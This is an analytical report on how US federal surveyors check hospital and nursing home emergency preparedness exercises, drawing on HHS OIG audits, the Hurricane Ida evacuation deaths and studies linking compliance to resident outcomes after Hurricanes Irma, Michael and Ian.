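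The hospital in the ventilator example could therefore record the eleven-minute delay, correct an old telephone number in its emergency plan and show the surveyor both documents, yet leave the spare batteries in their locked cupboard. HHS OIG suggested that CMS could tell surveyors to check that every gap found in an exercise appears as an update to the programme.

This is paper compliance, which means meeting a requirement by holding the right documents, whether or not the organisation could respond to an emergency. Even a facility that holds a real exercise and writes an honest analysis can meet the requirement and learn almost nothing, because the mandatory procedures do not direct the surveyor to ask how hard the exercise was or whether staff would do better next time.

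Surveyors also have limited scope to question the choice of scenario. Exercises should follow from the facility's risk assessment, but CMS does not expect surveyors to judge whether that assessment identifies the right risks. According to *Appendix Z E-Tag Updates*, a summary of CMS's 2021 changes, surveyors may consider the facility's location, but the facility decides how to rank hazards. A surveyor might question a hospital in a tornado-prone area that left tornadoes out of its assessment, but probably not one that ranked them near the bottom and rehearsed for kitchen fires instead.

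CMS can reasonably argue for broad guidance because a rural nursing home and a city hospital need different plans. Detailed tests could push both towards the same plan, and surveyors without emergency experience might apply them badly. HHS OIG acknowledged the value of flexibility but found that surveyors already hold nursing homes to different standards under the current guidance. More detailed instructions would probably help inexperienced surveyors most.

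Checking records can still catch a provider that held no exercise or never analysed the one it held, and managers who expect the check have a reason to schedule exercises. But the check is a much weaker test of whether the exercises prepared anyone for an emergency.

HHS OIG studied nursing homes, but surveyors use Appendix Z for hospitals too, so hospital surveys probably have similar gaps. A separate OIG audit, which covered only acute care hospitals, provides some evidence for this. OIG examined CMS's controls over hospitals' preparedness for emerging infectious diseases and recommended that CMS expand surveyor training and processes to include key planning areas, according to LeadingAge's *OIG Continues Examination of CMS Emergency Planning Controls*.

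### Seven nursing homes in Hurricane Ida

In 2021, as Hurricane Ida approached, seven Louisiana nursing homes with the same owner evacuated their residents to one overcrowded warehouse, a temporary shelter where conditions were unsafe and unsanitary. HHS OIG's *Most Nursing Homes ... Do Not Have Adequate or Reliable Emergency Power Systems* reports that seven residents died. The March 2025 report puts the number at five, but the news story it cites also gives seven.

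Louisiana's survey agency reported afterwards that all seven homes had met the federal emergency preparedness requirements. None had received an emergency planning deficiency in its last three inspections. The agency also said that it had not been responsible for assessing the contents of the homes' plans, and that it was unclear who was.

HHS OIG suggested that the lack of detail in CMS's guidance might explain how homes like these avoid being cited for deficiencies. That seems right, but better instructions for inspecting one home at a time might not have been enough. A warehouse could look adequate in the plan of a single home with a hundred residents. The danger becomes obvious only when someone reads all seven plans together, or asks the owner how many people the warehouse is meant to hold.

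The penalties came after the deaths. In 2022 the Inspector General excluded the homes' owner from federal health care programmes. The owner later pleaded no contest to criminal charges, and in July 2024 a judge imposed three years of probation and at least $2 million in fines and restitution.

Ida is an extreme case, but the Inspector General has found a similar mismatch between inspection results and preparedness elsewhere. During the first year of COVID-19, surveyors found no infection control deficiencies at most of the nursing homes with extremely high infection rates. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Reported Wide-Ranging Challenges Preparing for Public Health Emergencies and Natural Disasters* (2023) found that most homes met the federal emergency requirements, yet an estimated 77% reported difficulties with preparedness, most often with staffing and with transport during evacuations. That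 estimate covers only homes in areas at high risk of natural hazards. HHS OIG extrapolated it from 168 homes' answers to 3,097 homes, as AGG's *OIG Report Highlights Emergency Preparedness Challenges for Nursing Homes* points out. A home that reports difficulties is not necessarily unprepared, and may just be more candid about its weaknesses.

### States that read the plans

Some states do more than CMS asks. In the March 2025 study, 24 of the 52 agencies described successes that went beyond CMS guidance. Eighteen exchanged information with other emergency agencies before disasters, and three of them learned through these exchanges which facilities had taken part in exercises. Eleven had created their own training or tools for surveyors.

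In one state, the law requires the survey agency and an Emergency Preparedness Internal Review Team to review every facility's full plan. The team includes the local emergency office for the area residents would evacuate to, as well as the Governor's Office of Homeland Security and Emergency Preparedness. HHS OIG does not name the state, but Louisiana's emergency agency has had that name. Reviewers consider whether each plan is feasible and can request changes. Such a team would be well placed to notice if seven homes planned to evacuate to the same warehouse.

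A second state requires nursing homes to send their plans to the survey agency and to the county's emergency managers. The county gives each home feedback, which surveyors can read when they inspect the home. This avoids the shortage of expertise because emergency managers judge the plans.

Other agencies train surveyors to look for conflicts between plans. In one state, for example, surveyors consider whether the rest of the community would need the water that the only local grocery store has promised to keep for one nursing home. In another state, surveyors check whether a home that plans to shelter in place has seven days of supplies on hand, or written agreements to have them delivered before the emergency.

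The examples show that surveyors can examine a plan's content under the existing federal rule, at least where a state provides the people and instructions. HHS OIG did not test whether homes in these states fared better in disasters.

### What CMS has done since

HHS OIG recommended that CMS instruct surveyors on how to assess the contents of nursing homes' emergency documents, and that it encourage state agencies to share information. CMS agreed with both recommendations in February 2025 and promised to "explore the most effective and efficient way" to carry them out. CMS had told HHS OIG that it lacked the authority to require states to share information during planning, so HHS OIG recommended only that CMS encourage it.

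In its reply, CMS also pointed to the help surveyors already had, including Appendix Z, the 24-hour course and the annual test. This didn't fully answer the criticism, because the course teaches surveyors to use the procedures in Appendix Z, which HHS OIG had found incomplete.

The Inspector General's website lists both recommendations as "Open Unimplemented", with an update expected on 15 July 2026. Meanwhile, CMS's *Revisions to the State Operations Manual (SOM) Chapters 5 and 7* (2026) updated its instructions on nursing home inspections. Those chapters cover complaints, surveys and enforcement, according to Consumer Voice's *Summary of Chapter 5 & 7 Updates of the State Operations Manual* (2026), whereas the guidance on judging an emergency plan is in Appendix Z.

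CMS is also testing a "risk-based" survey, in which nursing homes that consistently perform well get a shorter, more focused inspection. CMS has not explained how closely inspectors would review emergency preparedness in the shorter version.

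## How well have hospitals and nursing homes complied?

Between 2022 and 2024, surveyors cited nearly 41% of the hospitals they inspected for at least one breach of the emergency preparedness rule, and problems with exercises were among the most common reasons. In nursing homes, exercises come first on CMS's list of failures. But these figures are a poor guide to how well providers rehearse. A provider can be cited for skipping an exercise or just for losing the paperwork, and one that held a very easy exercise may not be cited at all.

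### Surveys from 2022 to 2024

The most recent figures come from *Emergency Preparedness Deficiency Analysis Provider Resources* (2026), an analysis of deficiencies in seven types of provider by CMS and ASPR TRACIE, the federal government's information service on health care emergencies. Overall, 27.7% of surveyed facilities had at least one emergency preparedness deficiency, according to HFM Magazine's *CMS data highlights opportunities to advance emergency preparedness*. The rate was 15.1% at critical access hospitals and nearly 41% at other hospitals, including psychiatric ones.

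The gap is large given that both groups face the same emergency preparedness requirements and inspectors generally visit both at least once every three years. HFM Magazine does not explain it.

It is also unclear which hospitals the 41% describes. Private accreditors carry out most routine hospital inspections, and the article does not specify whether CMS's data include their findings. If the data cover only state agencies' surveys, they overrepresent unaccredited hospitals and hospitals that someone had complained about, and the rate for all hospitals could be quite different.

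CMS's list of the most common deficiencies in nursing homes appears in LeadingAge Ohio's *Survey Tip of the Week* (2026). It overlaps heavily with the hospital list:

| Hospitals and critical access hospitals | Nursing homes |
|---|---|
| Emergency power | Exercises |
| Exercises | Reviewing and updating the emergency plan |
| Food, water and other subsistence needs | Emergency power |
| Planning and annual plan review | Subsistence needs |
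| Risk assessment and patient population | Training |

The order presumably reflects how often surveyors cited each failure. The reference to "annual" review is odd, because since 2019 hospitals have had to review their plans only every two years.

The high ranking of exercises on both lists is a little surprising. A provider may fail the power requirement because a generator is expensive, but a tabletop exercise needs only a room, a facilitator and some staff time. Providers more likely miss exercises because nobody keeps track of what is due, especially where managers change often.

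### How often surveyors cite the exercise requirement

*Assessment of Regional Nursing Home Preparedness for and Regulatory Responsiveness to Wildfire* (Festa, Throgmorton and colleagues, 2023) reports how many nursing homes in the western United States were cited under E-0039, the code for exercise failures, from 2017 to 2019. Surveyors cited 29.9% of homes in the Pacific/Southwest region (including California), 29.7% in the Pacific Northwest and 12.5% in the Mountain West. E-0039 was the most common of the critical deficiencies in all three regions. The more recent figures from HFM Magazine and LeadingAge Ohio don't include a separate rate for E-0039.

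In total, 572 of 2,154 homes, or about 27%, received at least one such citation during the period. Homes had 2.6 inspections on average in that time, so the chance of a citation at any single inspection was lower. CMS did not start enforcing the rule until November 2017, so the citations must come from roughly the last two years of the period.

In its *2024 Virginia Long Term Care Infrastructure Pilot Program Education Series* (2024), Jensen Hughes, a consultancy that advises health care providers on emergency management, told long-term care staff how homes usually fall short. Some had not held two exercises. Some had not joined a community exercise and had no record of trying to find one. Others had no after-action report, or no written record of how they had analysed the exercise and updated their emergency programme.

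Only the first of these failures clearly means that staff missed a rehearsal. A home with no after-action report may have held a useful exercise but never written it up, or the report may be on the laptop of a manager who has since left. The surveyor would use the same code for either home as for one that had held no exercise.

### Unannounced visits to 154 nursing homes

HHS OIG's *Audits of Nursing Home Life Safety and Emergency Preparedness in Eight States* (2022) reports that auditors made unannounced visits to 154 nursing homes between January 2018 and November 2019 and found failures in fire safety or emergency preparedness at 150 of them. Of the 2,233 failures, 1,139 concerned emergency preparedness, an average of more than seven per home.

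Of the emergency preparedness failures, 331 involved communication plans and 245 involved training and testing. The rest involved emergency plans (229), arrangements for evacuating, sheltering and tracking people (194), and supplies and power (140).

Some homes had not held the annual full-scale exercise or the second yearly exercise, and some had not analysed the exercises they did hold. HHS OIG did not count these failures separately, and the 245 also includes training failures, such as inadequate instruction for new staff, so the audits don't show how many homes had skipped an exercise.

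The auditors also found that staff at many homes had used a generic template for the emergency plan without adapting it. Several plans contained the same sentence about "a rigorously maintained generator", including one from a home that had no generator. A tabletop exercise about a power cut would probably have exposed that mistake as soon as the facilitator asked who would start the generator.

| State | Site visits | Homes | Emergency preparedness failures | Of these, training and testing |
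|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | January to April 2018 | 20 | 219 | 24 |
| Florida | July to November 2018 | 20 | 87 | 20 |
| Missouri | July to November 2018 | 20 | 149 | 46 |
| California | September to December 2018 | 19 | 188 | 28 |
| Illinois | October to December 2018 | 15 | 184 | 29 |
| North Carolina | December 2018 to May 2019 | 20 | 124 | 35 |
| Texas | February to May 2019 | 20 | 55 | 28 |
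| Iowa | July to November 2019 | 20 | 133 | 35 |
| Total | | 154 | 1,139 | 245 |

The training and testing failures weren't confined to the first few months of enforcement, when nursing homes might still have been getting used to the new rule. The auditors recorded fewer of these failures in New York, where they began two months after enforcement started, than in Iowa, which they visited last. This comparison can't establish a trend, because the states are different.

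HHS OIG did not choose the homes at random, so these audits do not show that 97% of American nursing homes break the rules. It picked 15 to 20 in each state based on risk factors, including how many high-risk deficiencies they already had. In Texas, it chose 20 of 1,229 homes for their closeness to the Gulf of Mexico and their high number of past deficiencies, according to HHS OIG's *Life Safety and Emergency Preparedness Deficiencies Found at 18 of 20 Texas Nursing Homes*. In its reply to the eight-state report, CMS pointed out that such a sample gives no insight into overall compliance, but accepted that the work shed light on "persistent problems at select low-performing nursing homes".

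CMS was right about the statistics. But state surveyors had already cited many of these homes, and the citations had evidently not brought them into full compliance. HHS OIG blamed poor oversight by managers and state agencies, staff turnover, and the lack of mandatory standard life safety training. State agencies can inspect homes with repeated deficiencies more often than the usual schedule requires, but they had limited resources to do so.

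### Later audits and a random sample

HHS OIG then audited nursing homes in eight more states and added infection control to its checks. It published the results for Georgia, New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Washington, Ohio, Oklahoma, Colorado and Massachusetts between September 2023 and October 2024.

The law firm Hall Render's *OIG Reveals Nursing Homes Challenged with Life Safety and Emergency Preparedness Regulations* (2024) describes the Massachusetts audit, which followed the same pattern as the earlier ones. In October and November 2023, auditors visited 20 of the state's 347 nursing homes, again chosen by risk, and found failures at all 20. Of the 236 failures, 57 concerned emergency preparedness, including training and testing. HHS OIG again blamed turnover among managers and staff, which left some homes unaware of federal requirements.

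That is just under three emergency preparedness failures per home, compared with more than seven in the first series. The difference doesn't necessarily mean that homes improved, because Massachusetts was not in the first series and the Texas homes had already averaged under three in 2019.

For its April 2026 report on emergency power, HHS OIG examined a random sample of 100 nursing homes and found problems at 72. From this it estimated that 73% of nursing homes nationwide had inadequate or unreliable emergency power, with a 90% confidence interval of 65% to 80%. The most common problem was incomplete maintenance records.

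The 73% includes homes that may have broken no rule, because HHS OIG counted those with less than three days of fuel or with generators at least 40 years old, and CMS sets no such limits. The study did not check exercises. Still, it suggests that poor compliance extends beyond homes with bad records, at least for generators.

Routine state surveys find fewer problems. HHS OIG studied nursing homes in areas at high risk of disasters in 2023 and found that only 24% had been cited for an emergency preparedness deficiency at their most recent survey. Comparing this figure with the audit results doesn't show how much state surveyors miss, because the audits deliberately covered weak homes and the generator study applied stricter standards.

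### Do homes near floods and wildfires comply better?

CMS lets each provider base its exercises and plans on its own risks, so ideally the homes in most danger would take preparedness most seriously. Festa and colleagues tested this in two studies. *Association of Nursing Home Exposure to Hurricane-Related Inundation With Emergency Preparedness* (Festa, Throgmorton and colleagues, 2023) covered 5,914 homes in Atlantic and Gulf Coast states, and the western study covered 2,218.

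In the flood study, a home counted as exposed if a hurricane could put at least two feet of water on its site, about the depth at which roads become impassable and ground evacuation becomes unsafe. This applied to 617 homes (10.4%). In the wildfire study, a home counted as exposed if it was within five kilometres of land in the top 15% of national wildfire hazard, which applied to 1,219 homes (55%).

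Both studies measured preparedness the same way. The researchers selected the deficiencies they considered most critical from 252 possible emergency preparedness deficiencies, then checked whether surveyors had cited each home for any of them from 2017 to 2019. In the coastal sample, surveyors had cited 29.8% of homes for at least one.

The results are odds ratios. In the Mountain West, for example, surveyors recorded a critical deficiency at 87 exposed homes and none at the other 128, so the odds were 87 to 128, or 0.68. Among unexposed homes, the odds were 47 to 146, or 0.32. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 2.1. A ratio of 1 would mean that exposure made no difference, and a ratio below 1 would mean that exposed homes did better. Critical deficiencies were recorded at 40.5% of exposed homes and 24.4% of unexposed homes, so exposed homes were about 1.7 times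 as likely to have one, not 2.1 times.

The ratios in the table are adjusted for differences between the homes, such as size, ownership and the share of residents on Medicaid. The last column compares the number of critical deficiencies instead of whether a home had any. Brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Hazard and region | Odds ratio for any critical deficiency | Ratio of the number of deficiencies |
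|---|---|---|
| Flood: New England | 0.87 (0.48–1.57) | 0.96 (0.54–1.73) |
| Flood: New York and New Jersey | 1.27 (0.93–1.75) | 1.22 (0.79–1.91) |
| Flood: Mid-Atlantic | 1.91 (1.15–3.20) | 2.51 (1.41–4.47) |
| Flood: Southeast and Eastern Gulf | 0.96 (0.79–1.16) | 1.04 (0.83–1.32) |
| Flood: Western Gulf | 0.74 (0.47–1.18) | 0.55 (0.36–0.86) |
| Wildfire: New Mexico | 1.07 (0.77–1.49) | 1.25 (0.80–1.95) |
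| Wildfire: Mountain West | 2.12 (1.50–3.01) | 1.54 (1.00–2.38) |
| Wildfire: Pacific/Southwest | 1.00 (0.91–1.10) | 1.01 (0.89–1.14) |
| Wildfire: Pacific Northwest | 1.84 (1.55–2.18) | 1.39 (1.06–1.83) |

Exposed homes did clearly better in only one region, the Western Gulf, and only on the number of deficiencies. They did worse in the Mid-Atlantic, the Mountain West and the Pacific Northwest. The Mid-Atlantic result is fragile because the region had just 30 exposed homes and the odds ratio was not statistically significant after a correction for testing several regions. The difference in the number of deficiencies there was still significant after the correction.

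Regulators did not seem to focus on the homes at greatest risk either. Among Mountain West homes with critical deficiencies, surveyors took an average of 91 days longer to reinspect those exposed to wildfire risk than those that were not, after adjustment. Festa and colleagues suggest that managers and regulators may not know which homes are near wildfire hazards. Long distances in rural areas could also explain part of the delay.

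Another possible explanation is that surveyors look harder at homes they think are in danger, which would make exposed homes appear worse. If so, one might expect the association to grow stronger with more severe exposure. Festa and colleagues checked for this and found no consistent pattern, which makes the explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

Another weakness of the wildfire study is that it did not adjust for the state, so differences between, say, Colorado's and Montana's inspectors could account for some of the apparent effect of wildfire risk in the Mountain West. In the Southeast, surveyors cited 40.1% of flood-exposed homes and 24.0% of the others, but the difference disappeared after Festa and colleagues adjusted for the state and the homes' characteristics. One plausible reason is that more of the exposed homes were in states where surveyors issue more citations.

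### Is the Western Gulf a model?

Festa and colleagues propose the Western Gulf (Texas and Louisiana in their study) as a possible model for other regions. They suggest that nursing homes and regulators there may have learned from Hurricanes Katrina and Rita in 2005.

The Inspector General's Texas audit offers some support. The 20 homes audited were close to the Gulf and had poor records, yet Texas had the fewest emergency preparedness failures of any state in the first series. None of the failures were in arrangements for evacuation, sheltering and tracking. Even so, exercises and training accounted for 28 of the 55 failures.

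A low number of deficiencies can mean that homes are ready or that nobody has looked closely. The seven Louisiana homes in the Hurricane Ida disaster had clean inspection records. Some of those inspections probably fell within the period Festa and colleagues studied, and if so, they helped make the region look well prepared.

### What a deficiency count can show

A deficiency count can give a rough idea of how many providers fail to meet the minimum. It is most useful for comparing similar providers that the same agency inspects in the same way.

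Comparisons between regions are much less reliable. From 2017 to 2019, surveyors recorded at least one critical deficiency at about 77% of nursing homes in the Pacific/Southwest but only 18% in the Mid-Atlantic. Some of that difference may be real, but some probably reflects differences in how surveyors judge homes, because state agencies have told the Inspector General that surveyors apply CMS's guidance inconsistently.

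Citation counts are least informative about the quality of exercises. One small hospital might join the county's full-scale exercise, find a dozen problems and fix most of them, but never write the required analysis. Another might file complete records of an undemanding functional exercise and a twenty-minute tabletop exercise about a kitchen fire, and report no problems after either. A surveyor would cite the first hospital and probably not the second, even though the first learned far more.

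HHS OIG found that CMS's procedures give surveyors no direction on how to cite a nursing home when the contents of its exercise records raise concerns. Festa and colleagues acknowledge in both exposure studies that meeting the administrative requirements does not guarantee an effective response.

HHS OIG's *CMS Should Take Additional Actions to Help Hospitals Prepare*, an audit of preparations for infectious disease outbreaks, found that CMS did not ensure that hospitals' emergency plans met the needs of all at-risk patients. A hospital with no cited deficiencies could therefore still have a plan that overlooked some at-risk patients.

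### The quality of after-action reports

After-action reports should be a better guide to what an exercise achieved, but they are hard to study because CMS does not require hospitals to send them to anyone.

A 2012 study, *Use of After Action Reports (AARs) to Promote Organizational and Systems Learning*, found that many reports on emergency responses gave no specific examples of what had gone wrong and did not analyse the root causes. Reports by health departments and health care providers varied widely in structure and quality, which made it slow and difficult to identify problems shared by several organisations. The study suggests likely reasons, including limited staff, competing priorities, political concerns and differences in evaluation skill.

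A hospital needs to know the root cause of a problem to correct it. In the ventilator example, a report that mentioned the delay but not the locked cupboard would do little to help the hospital prevent another delay.

The 2012 study predates the CMS rule and covers more than hospitals, so it can't show whether hospitals' reports have improved since 2017. The rule gave hospitals a reason to write more reports. But CMS did not prescribe a structure or require hospitals to analyze root causes, so the rule did little to address the weaknesses the study identified.

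Research on exercises has similar problems. A 2025 review, *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, included only 15 studies, most of them about tabletop exercises. Only six gave enough information to satisfy more than half of the reviewers' quality criteria. Researchers often failed to explain clearly their research question or how they collected or analysed their data.

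## Are patients safer where providers comply?

Nobody has shown that patients are safer where providers comply. Researchers found that nursing home residents were about as likely to die or be hospitalized after two hurricanes whether or not their home had met the federal fire and emergency standards. During COVID-19, nursing homes with more emergency preparedness citations had slightly more cases and deaths, but other differences between the homes could explain that. Research on hospital exercises suggests that they improve staff's knowledge and confidence and lead hospitals to fix their plans. But researchers have rarely studied how those staff perform in a real emergency, let alone compared what happened to their patients.

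### Hurricane Irma, two months before enforcement

Hurricane Irma reached Florida on 10 September 2017, two months before CMS began to enforce the rule, so deaths after the storm give a rough baseline. Brown University's *When disasters strike, nursing home residents face considerable risk* (2020) describes a study that compared 61,564 residents aged 65 or over in 640 Florida nursing homes with a similar group from 2015. The 2017 group had 262 more deaths within 30 days of the storm, or about four per 1,000 residents, and 433 more within 90 days.

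The worst case was the Rehabilitation Center at Hollywood Hills, a nursing home where 12 residents died from the effects of heat after the air conditioning lost power. The temperature inside reached an estimated 99°F (37°C) or more. *Sheltering in Danger* (2018), a report by the Senate Finance Committee's minority staff, concluded that the deaths were preventable. It found that the administrators failed to recognise the danger and did not move the residents, although there was a hospital next door. It also found major gaps in the new CMS rule, so in the committee staff's view, earlier enforcement would not have solved the problem.

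Other facilities' plans failed in less deadly ways. For *You Just Forge Ahead* (2021), Peterson, Dobbs and colleagues interviewed 89 owners and managers representing 30 nursing homes and 70 assisted-living communities, most of which the CMS rule does not cover. All had prepared to some extent, and Florida already required counties to review the facilities' disaster plans every year.

Many of the plans failed where they relied on others. One nursing home's plan had not allowed for the whole state leaving at once, and the home had to evacuate when no fuel was available. Managers found that the places they had planned to evacuate to were full or unavailable. At a nursing home that did not evacuate, one nurse cared for 60 residents alone for 49 hours.

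A community exercise might have exposed some of these problems, such as several homes counting on the same destination. But few interviewees were involved with health care coalitions, the local groups that organise such exercises, though one nursing home manager described a yearly tabletop exercise with the county's emergency office. Peterson and colleagues thought managers with corporate support or previous hurricane experience coped better, but the researchers recruited volunteers through industry conferences and did not measure how residents fared.

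The interviews cover only one storm, so they cannot show whether the CMS rule later helped. Florida also changed its law after Irma to require every nursing home and assisted-living community to have backup power for cooling. This complicates any comparison with later Florida hurricanes, because the state's rule may have made homes safer.

### Compliance and survival after Hurricane Ian

The most detailed test of the federal standards is a study of Hurricane Ian, which struck in September 2022. *Federal inspection timing, not compliance, associated with nursing home post-disaster outcomes* (Festa, Alexovitz and colleagues, 2025) followed 56,825 Medicare beneficiaries aged 65 or over living in the 920 nursing homes in the storm's path. It compared deaths from any cause over the next 30 days, and hospital admissions.

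Festa and colleagues sorted the homes by their record on the Life Safety Code survey, an inspection that covers fire safety and emergency preparedness. They called the inspection "lapsed" at 209 homes, where surveyors had not done one in the 16 months before the storm. Of the 711 homes inspected in that period, 309 had at least one deficiency and counted as noncompliant.

Compliant homes may differ from noncompliant ones in other ways, such as having healthier residents. To adjust for this, Festa and colleagues estimated how likely each resident was to be in a compliant or noncompliant home, given the characteristics of the resident, the home and the area. They then gave more weight to residents who were in the type of home that was less likely for them. After weighting, the two groups should be similar on everything the researchers measured, but they could still differ on things not in Medicare's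 records, such as how well a home's manager knew the county's emergency staff.

The results are hazard ratios. A hazard is the rate at which an event, such as death, happens among people who have not yet experienced it. The hazard ratio is the hazard in noncompliant homes divided by the hazard in compliant homes. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and 1.12 means the rate was 12% higher in noncompliant homes. Brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

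| Comparison | Death | Hospital admission |
|---|---|---|
| Noncompliant homes against compliant homes | 0.99 (0.86–1.15) | 0.93 (0.84–1.04) |
| Homes with lapsed inspections against homes inspected on time | 1.02 (0.89–1.16) | 1.12 (1.01–1.24) |

Noncompliance made no detectable difference to either outcome, but the interval for deaths is wide enough to include an important effect. If 30 of every 1,000 residents in compliant homes died within 30 days, the interval would include anything from roughly 26 to 35 deaths per 1,000 in noncompliant homes. Many nursing home residents die in any month, even without a storm, and the excess after Irma was only about four per 1,000. So the study might have detected no effect even if compliance had prevented a large share of the deaths that Ian caused.

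The result for hospital admissions is harder to dismiss. Its upper limit is 1.04, so noncompliance is unlikely to have raised admissions by much more than 4%.

Lapsed inspections were associated with 12% more hospital admissions but no clear difference in deaths. If 100 of every 1,000 residents in homes inspected on time went to hospital, the estimate for homes with lapsed inspections would be about 112, with an interval from 101 to 124. This is the study's only statistically significant result, but the interval barely excludes no difference, and the result would not remain significant after a standard correction for testing four associations. Inspections may also lapse most often where public services in general are short of staff, and those wider shortages could affect residents' health after a storm regardless of inspections.

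### Hurricane Michael and the problem of measuring exercises

Results were much the same after an earlier storm, Hurricane Michael, when compliance had no association with residents' deaths or hospital admissions. *Modernizing federal oversight of nursing home emergency preparedness* (Festa, Alexovitz and colleagues, 2026) describes this finding, which their team published in *BMJ Public Health* in 2026. Michael struck in October 2018, only 11 months after enforcement began, so surveyors may not yet have inspected every home under the new rule. That limitation doesn't apply to Ian, after which even residents of the homes with the worst compliance fared no worse.

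Neither study can show whether exercises protect anyone. The Life Safety Code survey covers more than 200 fire and emergency standards, and in the Ian study a breach of any one of them made a home noncompliant. A faulty fire door would make a home noncompliant even if its exercise programme was excellent, and a home that held only token exercises could still count as compliant. If exercises help, measuring them together with so many other standards could easily hide the benefit.

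Both studies also cover only nursing homes. The results may not apply to hospitals, which have more clinical staff and equipment and whose patients have different needs in a disaster.

Researchers have found large differences in how residents fared after the same two storms, but not between compliant and noncompliant homes. Among residents who evacuated, those from rural homes died at more than twice the rate of those from other homes. Rural and other residents did equally well where conditions stayed close to normal. Festa and colleagues suggest that rural homes struggled to bring in extra nurses, find ambulances or reach a facility that could care for their residents. Florida managers described similar problems after Irma, and a home with a complete written plan can still face all of them.

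### Why might compliance make so little difference?

One of several explanations Festa and colleagues offer is that the standards are pass-or-fail, so a home that just meets the minimum gets the same result as one that far exceeds it. This fits HHS OIG's finding that many homes reported difficulties with preparedness even though most met the requirements. But pass-or-fail standards can't be the whole explanation, because if the minimum itself protected residents, homes below it should have done worse than homes above it, and they did not.

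A more convincing argument is that the standards measure the wrong things. Festa and colleagues point out that surveyors check fixed items such as written plans, and that no benchmark covers what a home does during a disaster, such as changing the number and mix of staff. The nurse who spent 49 hours alone with 60 residents needed a colleague who could get to work more than a written staffing plan.

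They also blame the way deficiencies are graded. CMS took the scale from its health inspections, where surveyors can watch staff giving care. In fire safety and emergency preparedness, the scale gives nearly every deficiency the same severity grade, and therefore a similar penalty, so managers have little idea what to fix first. This would weaken their incentive to comply, but it doesn't explain why residents were no safer in the homes that did comply.

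Festa and colleagues suggest that the result for lapsed inspections may arise because surveyors with expertise in emergency management give informal advice during visits. However, they had no data on surveyors' qualifications, and state agencies often hire surveyors without this expertise. Such a surveyor could still pass on something useful learned at the last home inspected, such as where to rent a generator.

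Festa and colleagues also suggest that homes stay better prepared because they expect a visit. Research on routine care gives this some support, as longer gaps between health inspections are linked to poorer care. But a home whose inspection is overdue has more reason to expect surveyors next week than a home they visited last month. Festa and colleagues also cite evidence that homes improve briefly when they can predict an inspection, then slip back. If so, homes with overdue inspections should have been among the better prepared when Ian arrived. Expecting a visit explains the result only if managers in places with long backlogs had stopped expecting anyone to come.

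Inspections may also lead homes to fix things. A home that surveyors cited in January had to submit a plan of correction and may well have solved the problem by September. By the time of the storm, cited homes might have been in much the same condition as homes with clean records, while uninspected homes may still have had unnoticed faults. This would explain both Ian results. It would also mean that the written standards matter more than the comparison of compliant and noncompliant homes suggests. The published results don't show which deficiencies homes had corrected before the storm, so they can't settle the question.

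### The case for reform

In November 2026, Festa and colleagues argued that CMS should redesign the survey. They proposed basing inspections on each home's local hazards, such as flooding and wildfire, and on how rural the area is. They also proposed replacing pass-or-fail standards with graded ones that include how a home responds during a disaster, and writing a severity scale specifically for this survey.

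They acknowledge that the new schedule has drawbacks. More than a quarter of nursing homes are already overdue for inspection, so extra visits to some homes would mean fewer visits to others. Managers could also learn to prepare for the visit and relax afterwards if surveyors always came to coastal homes before hurricane season.

The proposal to inspect homes on time rests partly on the fragile result for hospital admissions. Graded standards are a sensible response to measures that fail to predict outcomes, but nobody has tested whether graded scores would predict them better. A surveyor could grade a home's response during an exercise by recording how long it took to bring in extra nurses or find transport. Festa and colleagues do not propose this, and surveyors would need more time and training to do it well.

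### A small association during COVID-19

One study partly separates exercises from other requirements. *Strengthening resilience in nursing homes* (Abahussain, Nambisan and colleagues, 2025) compared emergency preparedness citations from 2017 to 2021 with COVID-19 cases and deaths at 14,754 nursing homes. It left out fire safety and separately analysed training and testing, the part of the rule that includes exercises.

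On average, 12% of residents caught COVID-19 and 2% died of it. Each additional citation for training and testing was associated with 2.3 more cases and 0.7 more deaths per 1,000 residents, after adjustment for region, size and ownership. Citations for emergency plans were associated with more cases but not more deaths. Citations for policies and procedures and for communication plans had no significant association with either outcome.

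An extra 0.7 deaths per 1,000 is about 3.5% of the average death rate. An effect of that size would matter if it were real. The two studies don't contradict each other, because the Ian study would have been too imprecise to detect it.

However, there are good reasons to doubt that the citations had anything to do with the deaths. Abahussain and colleagues had no data on how widely the virus was spreading around each home, or on residents' age and health. Badly run homes may both skip exercises and neglect infection control. Some of the citations date from the pandemic itself, so a severe outbreak could have caused a home to fall behind on its training. The full model, including region, size and ownership, explained less than 1% of the variation in death rates. Abahussain and colleagues write that their findings highlight the "critical role" of adherence to the standards. That claim is much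 stronger than these results justify, and elsewhere in the paper they accept that the practical impact might be limited.

### What exercises do for hospital staff and plans

Hospital researchers have mostly studied exercises as a form of training. Many use the Kirkpatrick model, which separates what participants thought of the training, what they learned, whether they changed their behaviour, and how it affected the organisation's results. For a hospital, those results would include patient survival. Most studies measure nothing beyond learning or behaviour in a simulation.

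The findings on learning are consistently positive. For example, *Multi-stakeholder disaster healthcare training as a figurine-based tabletop simulation in coastal Karnataka* found that 78 hospital administrators, emergency staff and community workers in India scored higher on a questionnaire after lectures and tabletop exercises than before. But the study had no comparison group, and a lecture on disaster planning should by itself improve scores on a questionnaire about it. *Disaster preparedness knowledge and experiences among nurses* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a four-and-a-half-hour tabletop competition for 90 nurses from 30 Chinese institutions, using measures that included satisfaction and confidence.

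Randomised trials are rare. *Effective Educational Programs for Disaster Preparedness and Management*, a review of disaster training, includes one by Rohini and colleagues in India, who assigned 30 nurse educators to a training programme and 30 to a control group. The trained group did better on knowledge, skills and attitudes, and on a measure of behaviour three months later. This is good evidence that they learned from the programme. But the programme combined online theory with practical simulation, so the effect of the simulation alone is unknown. The participants were also teachers at nursing colleges.

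The most useful evidence for a hospital manager may come from four Swiss hospital pharmacies. Each held two full-scale exercises, at least four months apart, simulating a disaster with about fifty casualties. According to *Full-scale simulations to improve disaster preparedness in hospital pharmacies*, assessors found that staff carried out 69% of the expected actions in the first exercise and 84% in the second. The time to gather a crisis team fell from 23 minutes to 5.

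Some of that improvement may come from knowing what the assessors were looking for. But the first exercise also led three pharmacies without disaster plans to write them and the fourth to improve its existing plan, which familiarity with the test can't explain. The CMS rule is supposed to work this way, but it does not require assessors with scoring forms, which the pharmacies had.

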